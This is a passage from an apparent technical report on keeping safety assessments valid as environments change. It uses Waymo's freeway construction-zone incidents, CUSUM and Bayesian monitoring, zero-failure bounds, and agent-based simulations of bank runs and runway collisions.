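Leveson argues that a long list of assumptions is manageable, even though almost any of them could fail and nobody has time to watch them all. Keeping an assumption on the list, she says, does not commit anyone to an expensive safeguard. Shaping and hedging actions take care of most assumptions, and staff then only need to check occasionally that those actions still work. They can rank the rest by how severe the consequences would be. An early version of the method, applied to NASA's safety authority, produced 250 risks, fewer than the 600 metrics NASA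 was already collecting, and most of them did not need continual monitoring. Leveson also wrote down the assumptions behind TCAS and found the effort reasonable, though she acknowledges that this is an anecdote and not scientific proof.

This answers the worry about workload well, but the decision still depends on likelihood. Leveson describes the choice as one between possible and impossible, yet she would leave out a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible. She would do so because it has never happened and nothing has changed to make it more plausible. That is a judgement about likelihood, and she accepts that plausibility can be seen as a stand-in for it.

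A sensible compromise is to list every assumption that could fail and decide how much to spend on each according to how likely it is to fail. Suppose the failure of an assumption would do $100 million of damage, and engineers estimate the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected loss is $1,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year is not worth buying, but a check that costs $100 a year is, if it prevents more than a tenth of the expected loss. If the estimate is as wrong as the one for the batteries, the expected loss is $385,000 a year, and the engineers may discover the error through the $100 check.

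### The operational design domain

Designers of automated vehicles record some of their assumptions about the environment in an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is designed to work. Evidence that a car is safe applies only under those conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and automated vehicles, argues that every claim of trustworthiness is similarly limited to a particular system, task and environment. Operators then have to maintain the conditions that the claim depends on while the system is in use.

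Narrowing the domain lowers p in the formula for expected harm, so it can make a car safer without making it better at driving. The driverless taxi company Waymo narrowed its domain in April 2026, after some of its cars drove into standing water. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

This only works if the car or its operator can detect when the car is about to leave the domain. A rule against driving on flooded roads doesn't help if neither detects the flooding. The car also needs a safe way to stop driving. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that no single response is always safe, since an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping immediately can also be dangerous for a car in a fast freeway lane.

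### Looking beyond the road

An operational design domain mostly describes physical conditions, so it would not usually include a new law or a cut in a road agency's budget, although either could affect safety. The University of York framework by McDermid and colleagues covers more of the environment. It traces how the causes of a system's complexity lead to consequences that can make the whole system fail. It also lists controls that people can apply during design or operation, and factors that make those controls less effective.

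The causes fall into three layers, and each includes outside factors. In the governance layer, a self-steering ship may pass through several jurisdictions with different rules, or none, for ships without a crew. Regulations may also lag behind rapid technological change. In the technical layer, the surroundings may be too varied for the designers to describe fully. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle after failing to recognise them.

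The framework is more useful for prompting questions than for calculating risk. McDermid and colleagues call it a first version and say it would need more explicit links between the factors before anyone could use it for analysis.

A simpler way to search for outside changes is to go through five kinds in turn. For a driverless taxi, the search might look like this:

| Kind of change | Question | Example |
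|---|---|---|
| Natural | Could the weather, water or ground behave differently? | Streets flood |
| Social | Could people live, travel or gather differently? | Crowds at a fireworks display disrupt traffic |
| Political | Could governments or armed forces act differently? | Officials close an area to driverless cars |
| Economic | Could prices, budgets or incentives change? | A road agency gets money for more roadworks at night |
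| Technical | Could other people's machines or networks change or fail? | The power goes out across a city |

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that floods, fireworks and a power cut have caused trouble for Waymo's cars.

Because the sweep starts from changes, it can miss conditions that were there all along, such as the ferries in Washington State on which rental cars disabled themselves. The assumption behind the design was that a car moving with its engine off is being stolen. Anyone who looked for exceptions to that assumption might have thought of ferries, tow trucks and car transporters. An assessor should therefore search in both directions, from changes to the assumptions they could break and from assumptions to the conditions that could break them.

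Another weakness is that two changes in different rows can be harmless separately but dangerous together. People also tend to stop searching once they have found one plausible answer, so five rows can produce only five examples. Some changes will surprise everyone. A list of assumptions mainly helps with what McDermid and colleagues call robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, rather than resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseeable ones.

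### Closed lanes on California's freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the time, one of its engineering directors said that roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Lane closures were therefore a foreseeable part of the environment.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to recognise construction zones better, and changed its operations to identify planned closures. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

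On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo narrowed its operating conditions that day to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

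Waymo counted 11 entries into closed freeway lanes from 1 October and reported no collisions or injuries in them. Its overall crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A system can have a good average safety record and still have a serious problem in one rare condition.

The change in the environment was only part of the problem. The roadworks were outside the system, but in its summer recall Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Still, if a car has advance notice of a closure, it can take another route and does not have to recognise the cones. The record below covers the assumption that the car has this notice. It is an illustration with invented thresholds and deadlines, not Waymo's own record.

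| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The company knows about every planned freeway closure before a driverless car reaches it |
| Signal watched | Each morning, staff compare the road agency's log of the night's closures with the list the cars were using, and count any that were missing |
| Threshold | More than 20 missing per 1,000 closures in a week, or any car entering a closed lane |
| Response | Take driverless cars off all freeways in that region and find the cause |
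| Deadline | Cars off the freeways within one hour; a written explanation within seven days |
| Person responsible | A named safety manager who can stop freeway driving without asking the head of the taxi service |
| Condition for returning | Two weeks of test drives past roadworks, with a human driver, in which no closure is missing and no car tries to enter one |
| Signpost | The road agency announces a change in how it publishes closures |

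The comparison uses the agency's log because a car that fails to notice a closure cannot report it as missing.

Counting the closures missing from the list can reveal a problem before a car drives into one. Suppose that the cars' routes pass 1,000 planned closures a week, that 1% are missing from the list, and that a car drives into one in every 100 of those. The company would expect 10 missing closures a week and one entry every ten weeks. If the share missing rose to 10%, staff would find about 100 in the first week, far above the threshold. They would expect one entry that week, with a 37% chance of none. If the share stayed at 1%, the count would cross the threshold by chance less than once a decade.

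The rule about entries would probably have stopped freeway driving in the affected region before the Burlingame incident. The incidents on 5 and 6 November involved four cars, but Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports eight entries between 1 October and 6 November, so there were at least four others. It is easy, after an incident, to choose a threshold that would have caught it. A company that set the same rule in advance would have to accept shutting down freeway service after an entry that harmed nobody.

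The condition for returning matters because a response can fail too. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after the software update in June and after the company narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November. Its cars also illegally passed stopped school buses, and most of those violations happened after it said it had deployed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California's DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

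The record would not have helped with the highway patrol incident, because lists of planned closures don't include police decisions to hold back traffic. Those decisions need a separate record, which would need a signal from another source. Under rules California approved in April 2026, local emergency officials can send companies a temporary no-entry zone, which driverless cars must leave and stay out of, according to The Robot Report. But officers may hold back traffic for only a few minutes without anyone issuing a zone, so the car still has to recognise the patrol vehicles in front of it.

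## How do observations of the environment change an estimate of risk?

In the illustrative record for closed freeway lanes, nobody has to act until more than 20 closures in 1,000 are missing from the company's list. But a rise from 10 to 18 per 1,000 would still be evidence that the risk has grown. To use this evidence, an assessor needs a way to turn counts into a new estimate of the risk, and has to decide how much to trust data from before the change.

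### Measures, metrics and indicators

Denney and Pai define a measure as something people can observe directly about a system, its environment or its development, such as whether the runway markings were visible while an aircraft taxied. A metric is a number calculated from measures, such as how many operations had obscured markings. A threshold is the value a metric should stay above or below over a stated amount of use.

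A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines a safety performance indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to one claim in a safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines this definition in detail. ICAO uses the term for any "data-based parameter" used to monitor safety, so an airline can call a bare count an indicator. UL 4600's narrower definition is more useful for tracking assumptions, because a crossed threshold shows which claim is in doubt.

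Under UL 4600, a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold. But a claim can also fail in a way its indicator does not detect, so Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators too. For example, if an accident happens and no indicator for a lower-level claim had crossed its threshold, the company needs better indicators.

### Conditions, outputs and outcomes

An assessor can watch the conditions a system meets, what the system does, or the harm that results. For an aircraft that taxis by itself, the choice looks like this:

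| What to watch | Example | Speed | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | How often the runway markings are obscured | Fast | The environment has changed, but not whether the aircraft copes |
| Outputs | How often the aircraft's estimate of its position jumps | Fast | The aircraft is behaving differently, but not whether its estimates are wrong |
| Outcomes | How often an aircraft runs off the side of the runway | Very slow | Harm has become more common, but not why |

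An assessor can detect a rise in obscured markings much sooner than a rise in overruns. Suppose the assessor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting a rise in obscured markings from 5% to 6.67% of operations takes about 1,200 operations, while detecting a rise in overruns from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 takes nearly 2 million.

Hospital software has the same problem, because diagnoses arrive late. When the delay is long, people watch a model's inputs or predictions instead, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, and assume that a change in them hints at worse performance. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, warns that shifts in the data do not always affect performance. Outputs are also an imperfect guide to performance. For example, the number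 of sepsis alerts early in the pandemic did not show how many were wrong.

It makes sense to use conditions and outputs for early warning, and outcomes to check whether the warnings were accurate. UL 4600 does not accept reliance on outcomes alone. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it also recommends comparing the early indicators' predictions with later outcomes and recalibrating the indicators.

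### Updating the risk of a runway overrun

Denney and Pai show how to use observations of the environment in a risk estimate. Their numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real aircraft.

They use Bayesian updating, which starts with an estimate and a weight that reflects how much evidence supports it, then combines it with new observations. Before the aircraft enters service, the estimated chance of obscured markings is 5%, with the same weight as 10 events in 200 operations. Statisticians write this as a Beta(10, 190) distribution. With that starting point, Bayes' theorem reduces to adding up the counts:

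new estimate = (old events + new events) / (old operations + new operations)

Four events in the next 10 operations raise the estimate to 14/210, or 6.67%.

The aircraft has a safeguard that should disengage the neural network when the network cannot follow the markings. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%. Once the aircraft is in service, operators let it stray further before the safeguard acts. The safeguard fails to meet the original requirement in 4 of 10 operations. Combining these operations with the tests lowers the estimate to 30/42, or 71.4%.

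Denney and Pai put both new numbers into a model of how an overrun happens. The estimated chance of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations, which is 1.49 times the baseline. But the official risk category stays "low" because each category covers a range of probabilities, so Denney and Pai recommend also following the ratio to the baseline over time. When operators also delay the emergency braking, the estimate reaches about 24 per 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline, and the category changes.

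Splitting the estimate into parts also helps to find the cause of the increase. The estimated frequency of obscured markings rose by a factor of 1.33, and that of safeguard failures by a factor of 1.14. So most of the increase comes from the environment, even though the operators had loosened the safeguard.

The example counts inconsistently. It treats the safeguard as needed in all 10 operations, with six successes, but it counts obscured markings only in the four operations where the safeguard failed. If the markings were obscured all 10 times, their estimated frequency should be 9.5%, and the overrun risk roughly 2.1 times the baseline. If they were obscured only four times, the safeguard failed every time it was needed, so its estimated reliability should be 67%, and the risk roughly 1.7 times the baseline. Either way, the example's figure of 1.49 is too low. A real operator would have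 to record both when a safeguard was needed and whether it worked.

Denney and Pai's indicator for the safeguard allows at most two failures in 10 operations. But a safeguard that was exactly 75% reliable, as assumed, would fail more than twice in 47% of sets of 10 operations. Exceeding the limit is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false.

The markings deserve more attention than the small rise in the estimate suggests. If the true rate were still 5%, only about one in 1,000 sets of 10 operations would have four or more events. The estimate rose by less than two percentage points because the old record has 20 times the weight of the new one.

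### How old data hide a change

Adding old and new counts together is correct only if the rate has stayed the same. Suppose again that there were 10 events in 200 operations, but the true rate then jumps to 20%, perhaps because the airport stops repainting its markings. The next 50 operations bring 10 events. The pooled estimate is 20/250, or 8%, which is less than half the true rate.

The calculation also understates the uncertainty. Its 95% range is about 5% to 12%, which excludes the new rate of 20%. The estimate would take 400 operations at the new rate to reach 15%. A longer safety record slows the estimate further, so the estimate for a system with decades of good data can be the slowest to reflect a change.

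One remedy is a time window, which uses only the most recent operations. Another is discounting, which keeps old observations but steadily reduces their weight. For instance, each new operation could cut the weight of all earlier ones by 2%. Both methods effectively use less data, so their estimates vary more by chance. The table compares four choices, assuming that events arrive exactly at the expected rate. Its last column gives the standard error, or typical chance error, when nothing has changed.

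| Data used | Estimate after 50 operations at 20% | Typical chance error if the rate stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All 250 operations | 8% | 1.4 points |
| Last 100 operations | 12.5% | 2.2 points |
| All, discounted by 2% per operation | 14.5% | 2.2 points |
| Last 50 operations | 20% | 3.1 points |

With the shortest window, the estimate fully reflects a change in the rate within 50 operations. But if the rate stays at 5%, about one window in 10 will show a rate of at least 10%, and somebody will have to investigate the apparent doubling. With a window of 200 operations, this happens less than once in 300 windows.

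*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured how often software that watches a model's inputs raises false alarms. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with census-type data in which nothing changed. One common method, the population stability index, compares how the data are spread across ten bands. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it raised one on 1.6 days on average, and with 300, on none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days even with 50 records a day. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the method as well as the amount of data. Singh also concludes that stricter thresholds cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed results list the same number with and without them.

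If only the environment has changed, an assessor can keep the old evidence about how the system performs in each condition and needs fresh data only on how often each condition occurs. In the taxiing example, the 32 tests of the safeguard are still valid after a change in the markings. This works only if the assessor has described the conditions in enough detail.

Sometimes an assessor has only an overall record from the old environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving such a record partial weight. In its invented example, a self-driving car has completed winter traffic scenarios without a failure and now has to drive in summer. Difficult scenarios are less common in summer, 9% instead of 14%, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios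 can replace about 120 summer ones.

The method discounts much of the winter evidence because it is deliberately cautious. It uses the starting belief that gives the least confidence in the car, out of all those that fit what the assessor can justify. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing to that confidence. The method also depends on the new environment probably being no worse than the old one, so it would be little help to a company that had tested its cars in summer and was facing its first winter.

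### The cumulative sum

If an assessor knew when the environment had changed, there would be no need to guess how fast to discount old data. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method for detecting a change soon after it happens:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here x(t) is the latest observation, which is 1 if the markings were obscured and 0 if not. The allowance k is set between the normal rate and the rate that would cause concern. While conditions are normal, S tends to fall back to zero. After a change, x is larger than k on average, so S climbs. Because S cannot go below zero, a long period of normal conditions does not delay a later alarm.

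With k = 0.1, each operation with obscured markings adds 0.9 to S, and each clear one subtracts 0.1. Suppose h is 2:

| Operation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured (x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The alarm comes at operation 9. Three events spread over 60 operations would not have triggered it, because S would have returned to zero between them.

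A higher h gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For k = 0.1 and a sum that starts at zero, the averages are:

| Alarm level (h) | Operations until a false alarm, if the rate stays at 5% | Operations until an alarm, if the rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 11 |
| 2 | 343 | 19 |
| 3 | about 1,480 | 29 |

Each step up in h makes false alarms more than four times rarer and adds only 8 to 10 operations of delay. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) gives the general pattern, in which the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h and the delay grows only linearly. This is a much better trade-off than lengthening the window. At h = 2, the alarm comes after an average of 19 operations at the new rate, long before the pooled estimate reaches 8%.

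The choice of k determines which changes the method can detect. For measurements such as temperatures, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k halfway between the normal level and the level to be detected. For yes-or-no data, the best value comes from comparing how likely each observation is at the normal rate and at the rate to be detected. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this version for monitoring surgeons. If the normal rate is 5% and the rate to be detected is 20%, k is about 0.11. A rise from 5% to 8% would be hard to detect with this k, because S would still tend to fall. To detect small changes, an assessor needs a smaller k and more time.

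An alarm indicates that the rate has probably changed, but the data that triggered it give a poor estimate of the new rate. In the short series above, S rose above zero at operation 3, and three of the seven operations since then (43%) had obscured markings. That figure is likely to be too high, because a cluster of events set off the alarm. It is safer to set aside the data from before the alarm and estimate the new rate from later operations.

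The method can also monitor a system's errors if someone supplies the correct answers. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used it to track the share of cancers that a model found in 200 simulated batches of 1,000 cases. The cumulative sum detected a sharp, lasting drop quickly and with few false alarms.

The cumulative sum can miss changes when it monitors the errors of a program that adapts to new data by itself. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *The Blind Spot Paradox*. At a medium alarm level, the cumulative sum missed 8% of changes that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, and 96% of changes that raised it by 50 points. The program adapted so fast to the larger change that its errors stopped before the sum S could reach the alarm level h. Lowering the alarm level helped, but caused many false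 alarms on noisier data.

A missed alarm can matter even if the program has recovered, because other parts of the safety case may depend on the old environment, and nobody has learned that it has changed. When Minato and colleagues used a program without a built-in mechanism for adapting to such changes, the alarms returned, but after the largest change it was about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive one. An operator could avoid that loss by keeping the adaptive program in use and running a fixed copy alongside it, solely to monitor the copy's errors. Monitoring the environment directly would also work, since the program's learning does not affect it.

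### Penalising a violation at once

Another way to stop a large body of old evidence from hiding a problem is to treat unfavourable evidence differently from favourable evidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) does this for software that detects the cones around roadworks.

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

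belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before use, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6% and almost no uncertainty. With so much evidence, 10 more misses, counted in the same way, would lower the belief only to 95.2%. Yet 10 misses in a row could mean that the car is driving towards workers it has not detected. Herd and Heinemann first add some uncertainty, because the test data may not have been good enough. They then change how new evidence changes the opinion.

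In a driving simulator, the monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the software misses at least half of the nearby cones. It calculates an opinion from every 10 frames. If none has a violation, belief in the indicator is 10/12, or 83%, and the remaining 17% is uncertainty. With four violations, belief is 50% and disbelief 33%. The method combines this opinion with the existing one, as ordinary counting would. It then also moves some belief in the claim directly to disbelief, and moves more when the violations are stronger evidence against the claim.

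Herd and Heinemann justify this asymmetry on safety grounds. A violation may mean that the claim no longer holds, so someone should respond promptly, whereas 10 good frames are only weak evidence that it still holds. In the simulation, belief in the claim fell as soon as violations appeared and recovered slowly afterwards. In a short night-time run, much of the uncertainty remained because there were too few observations to resolve it.

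The result is better suited to triggering a response than to calculating expected harm. The method deliberately gives more weight to bad news, so a belief of 80% does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The method also assumes that the 10-frame windows are independent, but neighbouring windows may show the same cones from slightly different distances, so one badly placed cone could count against the software many times. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a set time, which would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

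Such a monitor is also harder to run on a real road. The simulator provides the position of every cone, while a car would need another source for this information, such as a second sensor or people who review recordings. Herd and Heinemann also propose raising the uncertainty when no fresh evidence arrives. The advantage of this form of discounting is that an old opinion becomes less certain without automatically becoming worse.

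### When no accident has happened

All of these methods need events to count, and serious accidents may be too rare. If each operation has a chance p of an accident, and operations are independent, the chance of no accident in n operations is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. If p were larger, a record of no accidents would be less likely than 5%, so after n operations without an accident, the upper 95% confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

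To show that an accident rate is below 1 in a million operations, an operator therefore needs about 3 million operations without an accident. At 100,000 a year, that takes 30 years. One accident in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. Over decades, traffic, weather and the people nearby can change, so the early part of the record may describe an environment that no longer exists. If conditions changed after 2.5 million operations, only the last 500,000 are direct evidence about the present, and they show only that the rate is below 6 in a million.

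The limit is an upper bound, not a best estimate. After 3,000 operations without a failure it is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such a bound in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. For example, an operator might replace a new safeguard that has never failed with an older one that fails once in 2,000 uses, only because the new one has a shorter record.

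Bayesian updating does not remove the difficulty, because the result can still depend heavily on the assessor's starting estimate. Suppose two assessors see the same 1,000 operations without an accident. One starts with almost no evidence, equivalent to one accident in two operations, and ends with an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. The other starts with the equivalent of one accident in a million operations and ends with an estimate of about 1 in a million. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from their starting points. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the same point about cars and uses the cautious method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues later applied to changes of season.

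The records can also be misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a driving decision often depends on the one before it, so treating decisions as independent is only an approximation. They also show that logs with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to be cautious. For example, a log may record that a car's safety monitor failed four times, but not whether it braked for nothing or missed a real danger each time.

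A clean record provides the least evidence about rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of the 3 million operations, or 30,000, took place in bad conditions. The upper limit on the accident rate in those conditions is then 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If bad conditions rise to 10% of use, they alone could cause up to one accident in 100,000 operations. This is 10 times the earlier limit of 1 in a million, although the system itself has not changed.

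Repeating the whole trial would take another 30 years, but an operator who knows which condition has become more common can concentrate on that one. About 270,000 more operations in bad conditions without an accident would bring the limit back to 1 in a million.

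## What can agent-based simulation show about changes that have not happened yet?

Counting missing closures or obscured markings can detect a change only after it has begun. An assessor may want to know earlier what would happen if fog became more common at an airport, or if a bank's customers became more nervous. One way to find out is to build a simplified computer model of the system and its environment, and make the change in the model.

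An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many agents (people, machines or organisations) follow rules, and the outcome emerges from their interaction. The simulations of drift based on Rasmussen's theory instead used equations for system-wide quantities such as cost pressure.

### How a simulation works

An agent-based model has four parts. Each agent has a state, such as where a pilot believes the other aircraft is. Rules determine what an agent does in each state, usually with some random variation. The environment supplies conditions such as visibility, wind or prices. A schedule determines when each agent acts, which matters because a pilot who brakes two seconds later may hit something.

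Modellers often use "environment" to mean everything around the agents, including parts of the system under assessment, such as an airport's own runway. To assess safety, they also need to mark the system boundary so they know what to hold fixed.

Modellers first adjust the model until it reproduces how the system behaves today. Then they change one outside condition, leave the system's parts and rules alone, and run the model many times with and without the change. A single run may be untypical, so they compare the whole spread of outcomes. Using the same random numbers in both sets of runs helps because more of the difference comes from the change and less from chance. Changing one condition at a time shows which one matters, but some changes are dangerous only in combination, so modellers should also test likely combinations.

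In *Agent-based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport*, Stroeve and Everdij (2017) recommend starting with a step that takes less work than programming. In a workshop, pilots, controllers and other staff describe what disturbs their work and how they deal with it. The modellers then write down the agents and their interactions in words, and reason through what would happen in a given disturbance. Sometimes this is enough to find a weakness without writing any software.

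### A bank run

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asked when a crowd of 100 people would riot. The same arithmetic works for a bank run. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling named bank runs as a use of a closely related model.

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who have to withdraw their money before that depositor does the same. One depositor has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The depositor with threshold 0 withdraws first, which leads the depositor with threshold 1 to withdraw. Those two withdrawals lead the depositor with threshold 2 to withdraw, and this continues until all 100 have withdrawn.

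If the depositor with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first depositor would still withdraw, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the run would end with one withdrawal. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. The bank has the same cash, loans and staff in both cases, and a survey of its customers' average confidence would find almost no difference.

The general rule is

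r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of depositors who have withdrawn by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. Withdrawals stop when F(r) = r.

Real thresholds would probably cluster around an average. Suppose they follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of depositors, and only the spread, measured by the standard deviation, changes. About two-thirds of thresholds are within one standard deviation of the average.

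| Spread of thresholds (percentage points) | Share of depositors who withdraw |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 11 | 2% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 13 | Nearly 100% |

Granovetter found that the jump occurs at a spread of about 12.2. Below that, the nervous depositors withdraw, but the next group is not quite nervous enough to follow. Slightly above it, each group's withdrawals are just large enough to make the next group withdraw. An assessor who extended the trend from the first three rows would expect perhaps 8% in the fourth.

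Chance also affects the outcome. Suppose that each bank's 100 customers are a random sample from a large population whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. Granovetter calculated that 37% of such groups would have nobody with threshold 0, so nobody would withdraw. In another 14%, one person would withdraw and nobody would follow. On average, about 12 customers would withdraw, but in about 3% of groups everyone would. A bank with enough cash for 50 withdrawals would fail in about 9% of cases. A single simulated run would probably show no failure, and the bank would seem to have plenty of cash from the average alone.

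These results can be worked out without a simulation because everyone in the example reacts to the same total. Real people pay more attention to their friends. If 48 of 100 people have withdrawn, a depositor with a threshold of 50% who reacts only to the total stays put. But suppose the depositor knows 20 of the 100, and 15 of those 20 have withdrawn. If each friend counts double, the depositor perceives a share of 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and withdraws too.

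Granovetter's group couldn't find a formula for the effect of friendships, so they simulated it with many random patterns of friendships. For the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result fell from 100 people to one in most of the versions they tried. The result for the crowd without a threshold of 1 hardly changed, and rarely exceeded 5 to 10 people. The arithmetic of the simple model doesn't show that the outcome of 100 is fragile while the small one is fairly robust.

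### Collisions on a runway

Researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) have used agent-based simulation to study accidents too rare to assess by counting them. *Safety Assessment of a Future Taxi into Position and Hold Operation* (Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker, 2013) examined a proposed procedure for busy airports. Under this procedure, an aircraft waiting to depart moves onto the runway as soon as the aircraft using the runway has passed, so that the waiting aircraft can take off sooner. The danger is that the departing aircraft moves onto the runway in front of one about to land.

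The model has eight agents: the two aircraft, their two crews, each aircraft's onboard electronics, the air traffic control system, and the airport with its weather. Each crew occasionally looks out of the window or at a display, and acts on what it believes, which may be wrong. The landing crew aborts the landing if it receives an alert or notices the other aircraft close to the runway. The taxiing crew can brake or drive off the runway.

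The model produces a collision about once in 58 million flights, so a simple simulation would need 58 million runs on average to produce one. Stroeve and colleagues instead split the problem into 120 combinations of conditions, such as good visibility with a failed alert system. They ran each combination up to a million times and weighted the results by how often that combination should occur.

In the formula for expected harm, a simulation like this estimates q, the chance of an accident in each condition. Weather records supply p, the share of flights in that condition. An assessor can then change p without running the model again. The last two columns below show what would happen if poor visibility became three times as common.

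| Visibility | Collisions per 100 million flights | Share of flights assumed | Contribution | Share if poor visibility triples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.46 | 95% | 1.39 | 85% | 1.24 |
| Reduced | 4.63 | 4% | 0.19 | 12% | 0.56 |
| Very poor | 13.2 | 1% | 0.13 | 3% | 0.40 |
| All | | | 1.71 | | 2.19 |

Each drop in visibility roughly triples the risk, but making poor visibility three times as common raises the total risk by only 28%, because most of that risk arises in good visibility.

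That result depends on how often the taxiing crew look for other aircraft. The two airline pilots interviewed for the study disagreed about this. One said that crews keep checking as they move onto the runway. The other said that crews stop watching an approaching aircraft once they believe that they have permission and that it is far enough away. The model's assumption is close to the second view. If crews check constantly, the total risk falls to about a tenth, and almost all of what remains is in poor visibility, so tripling how often visibility is poor would nearly triple the total. An assessor would therefore need to find out how often crews look for other aircraft before trusting any forecast about a foggier airport.

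*Runway Collision Risk* (Stroeve, 2016) reports results for a different mistake, in which a lost crew start to cross a runway while another aircraft is taking off. *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2009) studied the same kind of crossing. The table gives the chance of a collision once the crew have made this mistake.

| Alert system | Good visibility | Reduced visibility |
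|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Alerts for the controller | About the same | About 1 in 760 |
| Alerts for the controller and both crews | About 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in 6,200 |

In good visibility, crews usually see the danger before the controller can warn them, so control tower alerts make almost no difference. In reduced visibility, the same alerts cut the risk by a factor of 3.8, and tower and cockpit alerts together cut it by a factor of 31. An airport that judged its tower alerts by their performance on clear days could remove them and lose their protection in fog.

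The cockpit alerts also make the airport less sensitive to its environment. Reduced visibility makes a collision 25 times as likely without any alerts, but only a little more than twice as likely with alerts for everyone.

### When simpler methods are enough

Engineers usually analyse accidents with fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forward to its possible consequences. Both calculate risk from the probabilities of separate events.

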